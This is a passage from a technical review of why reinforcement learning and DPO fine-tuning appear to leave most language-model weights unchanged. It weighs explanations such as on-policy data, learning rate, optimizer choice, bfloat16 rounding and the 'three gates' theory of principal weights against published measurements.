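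The learning rate probably explains the different results. Adewuyi and colleagues used 0.0001 for the random sets and 0.000001 for full training. When only a few arbitrary weights can change, each has to change more, which an ordinary learning rate does not allow. The drawback of the higher rate was that training collapsed more often with random sets than with full training. Performance also fell sharply when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights were trainable.

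So the subnetwork that emerges from full training is probably one of many that could support the new behaviour. Its weights change readily under ordinary settings, which makes it a good choice to train at an ordinary learning rate. Its existence does not show that particular weights in the pretrained model were reserved for the task.

### Overlap between runs

Mukherjee and colleagues had another reason to think the subnetwork reflects something in the pretrained model, which is that different training runs change many of the same weights. If I₁ and I₂ are the sets of weights changed by two runs, the overlap from the first run's side is

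$$o_1 = \frac{|I_1 \cap I_2|}{|I_1|}.$$

o₁ is the share of the first run's changed weights that the second run also changed. If the second run's changes fell on random weights, o₁ would equal the share of all weights that it changed, or 1 minus its sparsity. For example, a second run that changes 40% of all weights should, by chance, change 40% of the weights the first run changed.

In one test, two DPO runs differed only in their random seed, and each changed 36.7% of the weights. Of the weights changed in one run, 60.5% also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. As a share of the whole model, about 22% of weights changed in both runs, compared with 13% expected by chance. Another 29% changed in only one run, so changing the seed alone considerably altered which weights were updated.

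The overlap also exceeded chance when the data, seed and algorithm all differed. A PRIME run changed 59.1% of the weights in a DPO run's subnetwork, compared with 23.0% expected by chance. Yu and colleagues found overlaps of 2.3 to 3.1 times chance between runs with different algorithms, teachers or data.

These figures rule out independent random selection of weights, but that is a weak baseline because it assumes that every weight is equally likely to show a change. Rounding alone makes changes easier to see in small weights than in large ones, and two runs from the same model start with the same small weights. Their changed weights would therefore overlap more than the baseline predicts even if the runs were learning unrelated things.

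One of Altaf's controls suggests that little of the common structure may come from what the model learns. He trained one model with DPO on real preferences and another on the same pairs with the preferred and rejected answers swapped in a random half. The first model preferred the better answer in 65% of held-out pairs and the second in 51%, which is about chance. He then compared the 16 strongest directions of the two updates on a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04. The real run scored 0.27 against the swapped run and 0.28 against a repeat of itself with a new seed and data sample. This measure compares directions rather than individual weights, but it shows that two updates can resemble each other without the models having learned the same preferences.

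### Training on data close to the model's own outputs

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on in-distribution data, meaning answers that the model was already fairly likely to write. They reason that a model needs little adjustment to learn from such answers. Reinforcement learning uses them when it samples answers from the current model, and DPO can use them too if SFT on the same data has already made them likely.

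Their best evidence separates the data from the training method:

| Method | Training answers | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, Llama 3.1 8B | from outside the model | 6.8% |
| SFT, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | its own answers, keeping the good ones | 91.2% |
| The same in repeated rounds (RAFT++) | its own answers, keeping the good ones | 69.4% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | not made likely by earlier SFT | 7.7% |
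| DPO, Tulu 3 8B | made likely by earlier SFT | 81.4% |

SFT on a model's own selected answers, known as rejection sampling, gave a sparse update, so SFT does not always change most of the weights. This suggests that the sparsity is not caused by reinforcement learning itself.

The Zephyr result is much less reliable. The paper gives 6.8% in its text and 7.7% in its table, and Mukherjee and colleagues do not list the model they compared Zephyr with. Zephyr went through SFT before DPO, so if they compared it with the pretrained Mistral model, the count includes the changes from SFT and is weak evidence about DPO.

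They also tested the KL penalty. GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 69.8% of the weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it. SimPO has no such penalty and still produced sparse updates. These results count against the idea that the penalty keeps weights from moving. Lee and colleagues had proposed this idea for GPT-2, although their conjecture concerned DPO and the size of the changes.

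Zhang and colleagues, a group that includes two of the original authors, have since put the argument about data into mathematical form. For SFT, they show that the expected gradient g_i of each weight satisfies

$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\left(\frac{\nu(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)} - 1\right)^2\right]}\;\sqrt{F_i},$$

where ν is the distribution of the training answers, π is the model's own distribution, and F_i is the weight's Fisher information. The first factor measures the mismatch between the two distributions. If a model trains on its own correct answers and gets half of the questions right, this factor is 1. If the training answers are ones the model would almost never write, it can be enormous. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the spread of the rewards takes its place, which cannot exceed 0.5 when each reward is 0 or 1.

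The bound limits the size of gradients on a model's own answers, but small gradients do not by themselves lead to small weight changes. AdamW rescales gradients much as RMSprop does, so a weight with consistently small gradients can move about as fast as one with large gradients. The total change also depends on whether successive steps go in the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.0000005, a thousand full-sized steps in the same direction move a weight by 0.0005, while a thousand steps in random directions typically move it by about 0.000016, barely above the tolerance.

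Measurements in *Do We Need Adam?* suggest that this difference is real. During SFT, each new gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.997 with the running average of earlier gradients. During reinforcement learning the similarity was −0.007, so the steps may largely cancel out. Sampling from the model could contribute to the low similarity, because the training answers change as the model does, and so could noise in the rewards.

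On-policy distillation helps separate the effect of the answers' source from that of the kind of feedback, because it trains the student on its own answers, as reinforcement learning does, but gives feedback on every token, as SFT does. Yu and colleagues found that it left 83% of the student's weights unchanged, compared with 27% for SFT on fixed data and 78% for reinforcement learning. The gap between distillation and SFT persisted at every tolerance they tried, from exact equality to 0.0001. This supports the data explanation, since sparse rewards cannot be why so few weights change in distillation, where the feedback is dense.

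Some models fit this explanation less well. Mistral-ORPO-beta started from a pretrained model with no SFT and learned from a fixed set of answers, yet 77% of its weights stayed the same. Yu and colleagues found that only 35% of weights were unchanged in JustRL, which was trained from the same student by reinforcement learning, so training on a model's own answers evidently does not guarantee a sparse update.

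### Learning rate, training length and optimizer

Comparisons of public models don't control for several other differences, most obviously the learning rate. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies it as the main influence on how many weights change. Reinforcement learning typically uses lower rates than SFT because large updates make it unstable. In the paper's GRPO experiments, training became unstable at rates above about 0.000005. The developers of Tulu 3 8B used a rate ten times higher in SFT than in DPO, which may explain some of the gap between 7% and 81% of weights unchanged.

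The rejection-sampling result avoids part of this problem because it uses the same loss as ordinary SFT. But Mukherjee and colleagues report learning rates only for the retraining experiments, so it is unclear whether the data was the only important difference. A cleaner test would train two copies of the same model, one on its own answers and one on outside answers, with the same learning rate, number of steps and optimizer.

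Training length and batch size probably matter too. In the PRIME run, the share of unchanged weights fell during training and then levelled off at around 80%. Mukherjee and colleagues take this, and the 86% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero after more than 8,000 steps, as signs that sparsity lasts. *Sparsity Curse* also reports a gradual decline. The two DPO runs in the seed test left only 63% of weights unchanged, compared with 81% in the public version, although all three started from the same Tulu 3 model. The seed-test runs used batches of 32 examples, a quarter of the size in the retraining experiment, so they made more updates for the same amount of data.

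The optimizer had the largest effect on the share of weights changed. Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO, using either AdamW or plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which does not rescale each weight's gradient. SGD needed a much higher learning rate. Average scores on six benchmarks were nearly equal (69.5 with AdamW and 70.0 with SGD), but AdamW changed about 9% of the weights and SGD about 0.01%.

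## How number rounding hides small weight changes

The learning rate and the optimizer affect the count of changed weights so strongly because most of these comparisons use bfloat16, a coarse number format. Reinforcement learning updates nearly every weight at nearly every step, but most of the updates are smaller than the gaps between the numbers bfloat16 can store, so they disappear when the training program rounds the weights.

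### The gaps between bfloat16 numbers

A bfloat16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for the remaining digits. The exponent determines which two powers of two the number lies between, and the seven bits divide that range into 128 equal steps. For a weight w with 2^e ≤ |w| < 2^(e+1), the gap between neighbouring storable numbers is

$$\text{gap} = 2^{\,e-7}.$$

The gap is 0.0078 between 1 and 2, and 0.0625 between 8 and 16. It is always between 1/256 and 1/128 of the number.

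Rounding sends every value to the nearest storable number, so each storable number covers the values up to halfway to its neighbors. Between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, a range that includes 0.02, bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A weight in this range that starts exactly on a bfloat16 number must move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes. At 0.000003 per step, that takes about 20 steps in the same direction.

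Near 0.001, the gap between storable numbers is 0.0000076, which is less than the tolerance of 0.00001 that Mukherjee and colleagues used. A weight of this size can therefore move to the next storable number and still count as unchanged. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues describe a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002. It passes more than 100 storable numbers, yet the two values count as equal under this tolerance.

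In bfloat16, a tolerance of 0.00001 can hide changes only in weights with magnitudes below about 0.002, because the gap between adjacent values is larger than the tolerance for larger weights. If both copies of Math-Shepherd were in bfloat16, the roughly 28% of its weights that changed by less than the tolerance must all have been below that threshold.

Zhu and colleagues instead treat two stored values w and ŵ as equal if

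$$|\hat w - w| \le 0.001\,\max(|w|, |\hat w|).$$

Different bfloat16 numbers always differ by more than 0.39% of the larger one, so only identical values pass the test for unchanged weights. Between 36% and 92% of weights passed this test after reinforcement learning.

### What happens in one step

Training programs commonly keep two copies of the weights. The optimizer updates a 32-bit "master" copy, in which neighboring values near 0.02 are about 0.000000002 apart. The program then rounds these weights to bfloat16 to make the copy the model uses in its computations. A change too small to alter the rounded copy remains in the master copy, where later changes can add to it.

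The optimizer determines how large each movement is. For every weight, Adam and its variant AdamW keep a running average m of recent gradients and a running average v of their squares. Leaving aside small corrections, they change the weight by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}},$$

where η is the learning rate. If the gradient stays constant, the fraction is 1 or −1 regardless of the gradient's size, and the weight moves by η. If the gradient keeps changing sign, positive and negative values cancel in m but not in v, so the movement is smaller. A burst of large gradients after a quiet period can push the fraction above 1, but with common settings never above about 7. With plain SGD, weights with tiny gradients barely move, which fits the very low share of changed weights that Mukherjee and colleagues found.

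In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky trained five Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models on mathematics with GRPO, at a learning rate of 0.000003. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero, yet each step left about 99% of the weights unchanged in bfloat16.

The typical size of the weights explains most of this. A weight that starts in the middle of a rounding interval and moves by 0.000003 is likely to round to a different value only if it is smaller than about 0.0008. In these models, 95% to 98% of the weights are larger than that, and the median is between 0.010 and 0.018.

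The paper lists bfloat16 as the precision of its main runs and describes the results as "pure BF16" in an appendix, so these runs may not have kept a 32-bit copy of the weights. A separate run on Qwen2.5-1.5B did keep one, and more than 99.4% of the model's weights still looked unchanged after each step.

In *SparseRL-Sync*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, and compared the two copies directly during training. The table gives the average share of weights that changed per step when the same updates were stored in different formats.

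| Format | Weights that changed |
|---|---|
| 32-bit | 99.46% |
| FP16, a 16-bit format with finer gaps than bfloat16 | 2.43% |
| bfloat16 | 0.61% |
| FP8, an 8-bit format | 0.07% |

The first and third rows were nearly the same under four other reinforcement-learning setups. In bfloat16, at least 98% of weights looked unchanged after each step in models with 8 billion to 671 billion weights.

### From one step to a whole run

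After one step, 99% of weights look unchanged, but after a whole run the figure can be as low as 36%. If every step changed a new random 1% of the weights, the figure would be even lower, at under 2% after 400 steps.

Successive steps mostly change the same weights. When Miahi and Belilovsky compared bfloat16 copies of the weights 32 steps apart, about 97% still matched. If each step had changed weights at random, about 72% would have matched. Hu and colleagues found that, by the tenth step, about 72% of the weights that changed in a step had already changed in an earlier one. Small weights change often because their rounding intervals are narrow, and a weight near the edge of its interval can switch back and forth between two rounded values.

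A larger weight usually has to move further before its rounded value changes. If the original model is in bfloat16, every weight starts in the middle of the interval that rounds to its current value, and how soon it leaves depends on whether its steps go in the same direction. The weight of 0.02 needs about 20 steps in one direction, but about 400 on average if each step goes up or down at random. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost no agreement between each new gradient and the average of earlier ones during reinforcement learning. Many weights could therefore stay within their intervals for hundreds of steps, even though the optimizer moves them at every step.

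Longer training gives weights more time to move far enough to change their rounded values. Zhu and colleagues compared models that different teams had trained with reinforcement learning, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-weight model. About 54% of weights looked unchanged in DeepScaleR, compared with 36% and 38% in two versions of ProRL, which trained for more than 3,000 steps. The data and algorithms also differed, so training length may not explain the whole gap.

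### Larger steps and finer numbers

If rounding hides most of the changes, a higher learning rate should reveal more of them. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate and report that the sparsity "largely disappears", although they give no figures. Miahi and Belilovsky's runs provide another test, because the learning rate in each rose from zero to its full value over the first 20 steps. The share of unchanged weights fell from nearly 100% to about 98% over those steps, then rose back to between 99% and 99.5% as Adam's running averages settled.

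Higher numerical precision should have the same effect. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, repeated their training in 32-bit precision and found no sparsity in the weight changes, with identical performance. They report this briefly and without a table, but it agrees with the 32-bit measurements from Hu and colleagues.

In 32-bit training, almost any nonzero gradient will register as a change. For a weight near 0.02, a single movement of 0.000003 is about 1,600 times the gap between adjacent 32-bit numbers. The absence of sparsity therefore shows that training reaches nearly every weight, but not that every weight moves far or that every movement matters. The identical performance is more informative, because it suggests that the models did not need sparse updates to learn.

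### Sending only the visible changes

Rounding has a practical benefit for large training systems. In reinforcement learning, some machines update the model and regularly send the new weights to other machines, which use them to generate answers. A bfloat16 copy of a model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB. In an earlier project that trained over ordinary internet connections, sending a model with 32 billion weights took 14 minutes on average.

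Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSESync system sends only the bfloat16 values that changed, along with their positions. In a test over the public internet, each transfer for a 7-billion-weight model averaged 108 MB, about 130 times smaller than a full copy, and the receiving machines reconstructed the weights exactly. Hu and colleagues made transfers 60 to 101 times smaller with a similar method, and in a 500-step run the rewards were almost the same as when they sent every weight.

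Machines that only generate answers lose nothing when changes hidden by rounding aren't sent, because they use only the rounded weights. But machines that train the model together and share their updates can't discard these small changes. In Miahi and Belilovsky's PULSELoCo, each machine sends only the changes large enough to alter a bfloat16 value, about 4% to 5% of them per round, and saves the rest to add to its next update. Models trained this way sometimes improved more slowly at first, which the paper attributes to the unsent changes, but by the end they had caught up with models whose machines shared every change.

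### Whether hidden changes matter

A hidden change does not affect a model running in bfloat16 until it contributes to a visible change. But if someone runs the 32-bit copy, hidden changes across all the weights can add up to a large difference in behaviour.

Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, ran a 32-bit and a bfloat16 copy of Qwen3-1.7B on 64 logic puzzles. After one training step at a learning rate of 0.000001, the 32-bit copy's accuracy rose from 17% to 84%. The bfloat16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps. The single step probably made the model use an ability or answer format it already had, rather than teaching it to solve logic puzzles. Either way, changing each weight by about a millionth was enough to cause the jump. Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate in the direction its gradient favours, so more than a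 billion tiny changes all push towards higher reward.

Later in training, the bfloat16 copy lagged 50 to 150 steps behind the 32-bit one. Standard checks don't detect this lag because they compare the model that generates answers with the model that computes gradients, and both use rounded weights. Gao and Gao compared the 32-bit and bfloat16 copies and found that the probabilities the two copies gave the same token typically differed by a factor of 1.1 to 1.6.

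The 32-bit copy sometimes scored 12 to 50 percentage points below its bfloat16 version. Training had sampled answers only from the bfloat16 copy, so the rewards never reflected the changes hidden by rounding. The optimizer may also have kept moving the 32-bit weights in one direction while the rounded copy stayed the same, and so moved them too far.

Gao and Gao address the problem by rounding at random. A weight 30% of the way from one storable number to the next rounds up 30% of the time, so the rounded copy follows the 32-bit one on average. They also compute the gradients on the same copy that generated the answers, because training with random rounding collapsed without this step. In 25 paired comparisons on models with 0.6 to 4 billion weights, their method was more than one point ahead in 18 and behind in one, with an average gain of 6.1 points. Ordinary rounding evidently hurts some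 training runs, even though Shenfeld and colleagues found no harm in theirs.

### When rounding erases the changes

Some programs save memory by updating the bfloat16 weights directly, without a 32-bit copy. A change too small to alter the rounded weight is then permanently lost. *Revisiting BFloat16 Training* (2020) identified this as the main numerical problem with training entirely in 16-bit precision. Rounding during the model's other computations did much less harm.

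Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, measured how losing small updates to rounding affects models that control robots. The training was supervised, so the study is only weak evidence of how sparse preference tuning is, but it shows how much small changes can matter. For the π0.5 model at its default learning rate, rounding erased at least 96% of the updates to the bfloat16 weights at every check. The model still succeeded in 89.0% of simulated tasks, compared with 97.7% when Singh kept a 32-bit copy of the weights. At a tenth of that learning rate, success was 5.1% without the copy and 80.9% with it.

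DPO is also affected. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, studied SFT, DPO and RLVR with and without a 32-bit copy. They varied k, the number of transformer blocks (layers) that training could change, and looked for the best learning rate at each k. Their explanation starts from how much one step lowers the loss:

$$\text{with a 32-bit copy: } \propto k\,\eta, \qquad \text{direct bfloat16 updates: } \propto k\,\eta^2.$$

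The extra factor of η arises because a lower learning rate makes each change smaller and also lets fewer changes survive rounding. Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the progress per step to about a quarter instead of a half. If the best learning rate keeps this progress roughly constant, it should fall in proportion to 1/k with a 32-bit copy and 1/√k without one. Going from one block to 16 would then mean dividing the rate by 16 with the copy, but only by 4 without it. The best rates that Chen and colleagues found roughly matched these predictions.

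A published bfloat16 model doesn't show which kind of training produced it. A weight that looks unchanged may have changed in a 32-bit copy that the developers never released, or rounding may have cancelled every update to it.

### What the sparsity figures still show

Anyone who downloads a bfloat16 model gets only the weight changes that survive rounding. Mukherjee and colleagues were therefore right that the trained models they compared differ from the originals in a minority of weights, apart from the smallest changes, which their tolerance missed. But when training keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, the optimizer moves nearly all of them, and most end up so close to their starting values that they round back to them in bfloat16.

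If a weight starts in the middle of its rounding interval and looks unchanged after training, it is still within about 0.2% to 0.4% of its original value. Rounding applies to SFT too, yet SFT visibly changes most weights. So reinforcement learning usually does move weights less, and its sparsity is largely a sign that the update is small relative to the weights.

Visible changes also overlap between training runs more than they would by chance. Zhu and colleagues compared five models trained from the same original with different data and reinforcement-learning algorithms. For each pair of models, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the middle layer for which they report figures, this overlap averaged 55% to 60%, depending on the matrix, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance. The visible changes also fell on small weights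 more often than chance would predict, as expected if rounding hides changes to larger ones.

Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding alone can't explain the pattern, because a 32-bit copy of the weights lets even tiny updates add up until they change the rounded value. They conclude that training must be consistently biased towards changing some parts of the model more than others. But even without such a bias, a weight would look unchanged if its updates cancelled out. As with the overlaps that Mukherjee and colleagues measured, small weights probably also account for some of the overlap beyond chance. A fairer test would compare the overlap among weights of similar size.

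## Which weights move, and two theories of why

The visible changes from reinforcement learning fall on some weights more than others, and separate runs from the same model often change the same ones. *The Path Not Taken* theorizes that the pretrained model's structure steers training away from its most influential weights. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) derives sparse updates for DPO from the loss function. Much of the evidence for both theories would look the same if the updates were simply small and rounding hid most of them.

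### Three gates

Zhu and colleagues describe three "gates" that shape an update. The first limits how far one training step can change the model's outputs. On-policy reinforcement learning reweights answers the model already gives, and most algorithms also clip the update. Clipping removes the incentive to move a token's probability more than a set fraction away from what it was when the model generated the answer. For small steps, this keeps the KL divergence between the new and old models small, even without a KL penalty.

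A limit on outputs implies a limit on weights. For a small step Δ,

$$D_{\text{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta^\top F\,\Delta,$$

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the outputs respond to movement in each direction. If the divergence is at most K, and the response (the curvature) is at least μ in every direction the step uses, then approximately

$$\|\Delta\|_2 \le \sqrt{\frac{2K}{\mu}}.$$

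So a step has to be short in directions where the outputs are sensitive to it. With K at 0.0005, a step could be at most about 0.003 long in a direction with curvature 100, but 0.3 in one with curvature 0.01. The bound is therefore loose in flat directions, and a large network has many of them. It also limits only one step at a time, so divergence can build up over many steps. When Zhu and colleagues trained a model without a KL penalty, its divergence grew throughout the run.

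The second gate is the geometry of the pretrained model, which they argue steers the limited step into flat directions. Measuring curvature over long chains of reasoning takes too much computation, so they use principal weights as a stand-in for steep directions. They find these weights by keeping the strongest singular components of a matrix and selecting the largest entries in this low-rank approximation. Earlier work had found that disturbing these weights badly damages reasoning. The third gate is rounding, which hides small changes.

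The step from the first gate to the second is the weakest part of the argument. A limit on KL divergence allows large moves in flat directions but does not push the update towards them. Gradients usually push it away from flat directions, because the loss changes only when the outputs change. The theory therefore relies on the measurements for support.

### Large weights and principal weights

Reinforcement learning usually leaves far more weights visibly unchanged than SFT does. Zhu and colleagues' best-controlled comparison used two models that were both trained from Qwen3-14B-Base and reached similar accuracy in mathematics. SFT left 18.8% of the weights unchanged and reinforcement learning left 68.3%, so the sparser update was not just the result of learning less mathematics.

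The learning rate could still explain the gap. In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with SFT and DPO on the same data at the same three learning rates. Without a 32-bit copy of the weights, SFT left 99%, 90% and 36% of them unchanged, from the lowest learning rate to the highest, and DPO left 99%, 91% and 37% unchanged. With a 32-bit copy, both methods changed essentially every weight.

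Zhu and colleagues also mapped where the visible changes fell in the five models whose changes overlapped more than expected by chance. The shared changes formed stripes. Whole rows of the attention query, key and value matrices changed in most runs, as did whole columns of the output matrix. In a separate run, the stripes were visible by step 240 and remained at step 1,200.

The theory's most specific prediction is that reinforcement learning avoids principal weights. The visible changes from reinforcement learning did fall on principal weights less often than expected by chance. But principal weights tend to be large, and rounding hides changes to large weights more easily, so rounding would also produce this result.

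Another comparison by Zhu and colleagues supports the rounding explanation. Some principal weights are small because the rest of the matrix cancels most of their principal part. These small weights accounted for much of the remaining overlap between principal weights and visible changes, and excluding them lowered the overlap further. If the model's geometry kept principal weights from changing, it should have kept the small ones from changing too.

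The 32-bit copy of the weights that Zhu and colleagues cite against the rounding explanation doesn't rule it out. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) found that bfloat16 weights stick at their old values even when training keeps such a copy. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare principal weights with other weights of the same size, or compare how the two groups move in the 32-bit copy.

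Two runs can change the same small weights but move them differently. *Sparsity Curse* found that updates in different reinforcement-learning models did not converge on shared directions, unlike those in SFT models.

### Singular values and singular directions

Zhu and colleagues next compared each matrix's singular values and strongest singular directions before and after training. Reinforcement learning left the singular values almost identical and barely rotated the directions, while SFT changed both much more. Six models trained to act as agents showed the same stability, as did versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and SimPO.

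The DPO and SimPO results are hard to explain with the theory. Neither method samples answers from the current model or clips its updates, and SimPO doesn't use a reference model, so the first gate, as Zhu and colleagues derive it, doesn't apply to them.

A small update is enough to produce this stability. Standard results on singular values, which Zhu and colleagues use in their own proofs, give

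$$|\sigma_k(W+\Delta W) - \sigma_k(W)| \le \|\Delta W\|_2, \qquad \sin\theta_k \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k(W) - \sigma_{k+1}(W)}.$$

Here σ_k is the k-th singular value, θ_k is the largest angle by which the space of the k strongest directions rotates, and ‖ΔW‖₂ is the update's largest singular value. These limits hold for any small update, whatever produced it. The updates Zhu and colleagues compared probably differed greatly in size. In the Olmo 3 models Shiromani measured, SFT moved the weights by 15% or 16% of their norm, and reinforcement learning from the base model moved them by 0.06% to 0.15%.

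A better question is whether reinforcement learning changes singular values less than a random update of the same size would. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that Mukherjee also co-wrote, tested this on a scale where a random update scores 1. Reinforcement learning averaged 1.02 to 1.35, depending on the type of matrix, while the SFT stage before it averaged 89 to 1,364.

A random update barely changes a matrix's singular values because there are far fewer of them than entries. A 1,500 by 1,500 matrix has 2.25 million entries but only 1,500 singular values. To a first approximation, 1/1,500 of a small random update's squared norm goes into changing the singular values, so their total change is about 2.6% of the update's norm. In the reinforcement-learning model, the change was about 3%.

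So reinforcement learning shows no special tendency to preserve singular values, as *ISO* acknowledges, while SFT departs from the random baseline. The comparison covers only one SFT stage, and weight decay could account for some of SFT's score. Weight decay shrinks all weights in proportion, which changes a matrix's singular values but not its singular vectors.

The same study found that the changes in singular values hardly mattered for performance. Restoring the original values after reinforcement learning kept most of the improvement, while giving the base model the trained values did not produce a similar gain. Training with the singular values fixed also worked well. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it needed 260 updates to reach the accuracy that AdamW reached in 400. Reinforcement learning evidently can work without changing the singular values, although nothing seems to make it keep them fixed.

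The contrast with SFT also depends on the order of training. *GRRR* (2026) compared updates in the coordinates given by the pretrained model's singular vectors. When reinforcement learning followed SFT, the two updates were nearly at right angles. When both started separately from the same base model, they were substantially more aligned. The paper also notes that random updates in so many dimensions are almost always nearly at right angles, so a near-right angle between two updates does not show that they serve different purposes.

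### Rotating a layer's weights

Zhu and colleagues' causal evidence comes from altering a layer's weights without changing what it computes. In attention, the value matrix produces vectors that the output matrix then transforms, so rotating the value matrix and applying the matching rotation to the output matrix cancel out. They did this in two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base, and in one of them they also shuffled the order of the attention heads. After reinforcement learning, the visible changes in these two layers overlapped with those of an ordinary run no more than expected by chance. The overlap stayed high in the unaltered layers.

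They conclude that the pretrained geometry causes the bias. But rotation keeps the singular values exactly the same, and the layer has the same flat and steep directions, expressed in new coordinates. Rotation instead changes the sizes of individual weights. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns neighbouring weights of 0.001 and 0.030 into about 0.022 and 0.021. Before the rotation, the first weight needed a shift of only about 0.000004 to look changed, and afterwards it needs one 16 times larger. The rotation also mixes the rows that formed the stripes.

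Shuffling the heads moves their small weights to new positions, so the old and new positions would overlap only at chance level, regardless of what caused the original pattern.

The experiment shows that the pattern depends on the weights and not just on the layer's place in the network, but the rounding theory also predicts this. A more informative version would undo the shuffle before comparing positions and rotate the changes in the 32-bit copy back to the original coordinates.

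### Training only some of the weights

If reinforcement learning has to avoid principal weights, training only those weights should work badly. Zhu and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-weight model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics tests.

| Weights trained | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
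| Principal | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Small | 59% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2% | 58.4% |
| Random | 74% | 55.3% | 56.9% |

Training only principal weights gave the lowest accuracy and moved the model's outputs away from the original most slowly. This fits the theory, but rounding would again produce the same result. At the learning rate used, 0.000001, most principal weights are too large to change visibly without many consistent steps. Training small weights worked better than training non-principal ones, although the set of small weights was also somewhat larger. The differences are modest, and Zhu and colleagues report only one result for each set and length.

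Raising the learning rate might have closed the gap. Adewuyi and colleagues matched full training by training a random 1% of weights at a learning rate a hundred times higher. Training a random set also worked better than training the same number of weights in only the first or last layer. Their explanation starts from Zhu and colleagues' limit on KL divergence but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that it matters little which weights training uses. They estimate that only about 44 directions matter for the outputs of a 0.5-billion-weight model on one task. If each direction is spread over nearly all the weights, almost any large enough random set can produce the required change.

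### PiSSA and other adapters

PiSSA is a version of LoRA that builds its trainable low-rank part from a matrix's strongest singular components. It can outperform LoRA in supervised fine-tuning, but the three-gate theory predicts it will suit reinforcement learning poorly. Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA at several ranks and learning rates. PiSSA gave no clear advantage, and at higher learning rates it often collapsed earlier.

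*Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) found a much larger difference. PiSSA's accuracy fell to 0.2%, compared with 42.5% for LoRA and 44.9% for training all the weights. But MiLoRA, which starts from the weakest singular components, reached only 18.0%. The theory implies that MiLoRA should do well, since it trains the part of the matrix that reinforcement learning supposedly tends to change.

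*Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) disputes one defence of the theory, which is that MiLoRA starts with values so close to zero that training soon pulls it towards the principal directions. MiLoRA's starting product had an average norm of 5.11, whereas LoRA trains stably even though its product starts at exactly zero. The trained MiLoRA model also kept a clear component outside the principal directions.

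*GeoRA* (2026) measured how strongly each adapter's update acted on different directions in Llama-3.1-8B. MiLoRA scored 0.92 for the weakest directions and 0.12 for the strongest. LoRA scored 0.15 for both, so its update acted no more strongly on the weakest directions than on the strongest. It also shifted the singular values by 21% of their norm. These results for LoRA count against Zhu and colleagues' suggestion that it succeeds because its updates avoid the principal directions.

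The size of the starting values may matter more than their direction. An adapter multiplies two trained matrices, so a step in one changes the product in proportion to the size of the other. PiSSA starts with large values in both, so the same learning rate can change its weights much more. To test this, one could choose each adapter's learning rate so that all of them move the weights equally far.

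### Steep directions and sensitive weights

Shiromani tested whether reinforcement learning follows flat directions without using principal weights as a proxy. The test measured the KL divergence caused by a small movement along an update, divided by the average for random movements of the same size. An update that kept to flat directions would score below 1. Reinforcement learning updates scored between 388 and 1,508, and SFT updates scored about 5.

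Part of that gap arises because SFT scores fall as the weights move further, but the gap remained when the updates were the same size. In training runs on Qwen2.5-0.5B, when the weights had moved by 0.13% of their norm, GRPO scored about 256 and SFT about 35, though the two used different data. Reinforcement learning makes small moves in unusually steep directions, which is nearly the opposite of the theory.

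Zhang and colleagues reach a similar view by looking at individual weights. They ranked the weights of Qwen3-1.7B-Base by sensitivity, again using diagonal Fisher information. The most sensitive 1% of weights included 47% of the 1% with the largest gradients.

Their explanation is that most weights do little to distinguish between likely next tokens. At a given position in the text, a weight's Fisher information is

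$$f_i = \text{Var}_{a\sim p}\left[\frac{\partial z_a}{\partial \theta_i}\right],$$

where z_a is the score of token a and p is the model's distribution over next tokens. After "She drank a cup of", a weight that raises the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally barely affects the choice between them. Its Fisher information is therefore small, and so is its expected gradient.

That explains small gradients better than small updates, since AdamW rescales each weight's gradient. Shiromani measured how far public reinforcement-learning updates concentrate on sensitive weights, and they scored only 1.0 to 2.0 on a scale where 1 means no concentration within each matrix. When Shiromani trained models at a low learning rate without a 32-bit copy of the weights, the score rose to between 5 and 14, because only small weights could move. So the steepness of an update comes mostly from how its many changes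 combine, and numerical precision alone can make an update look concentrated on sensitive weights.

### DPO as a maximum-margin problem

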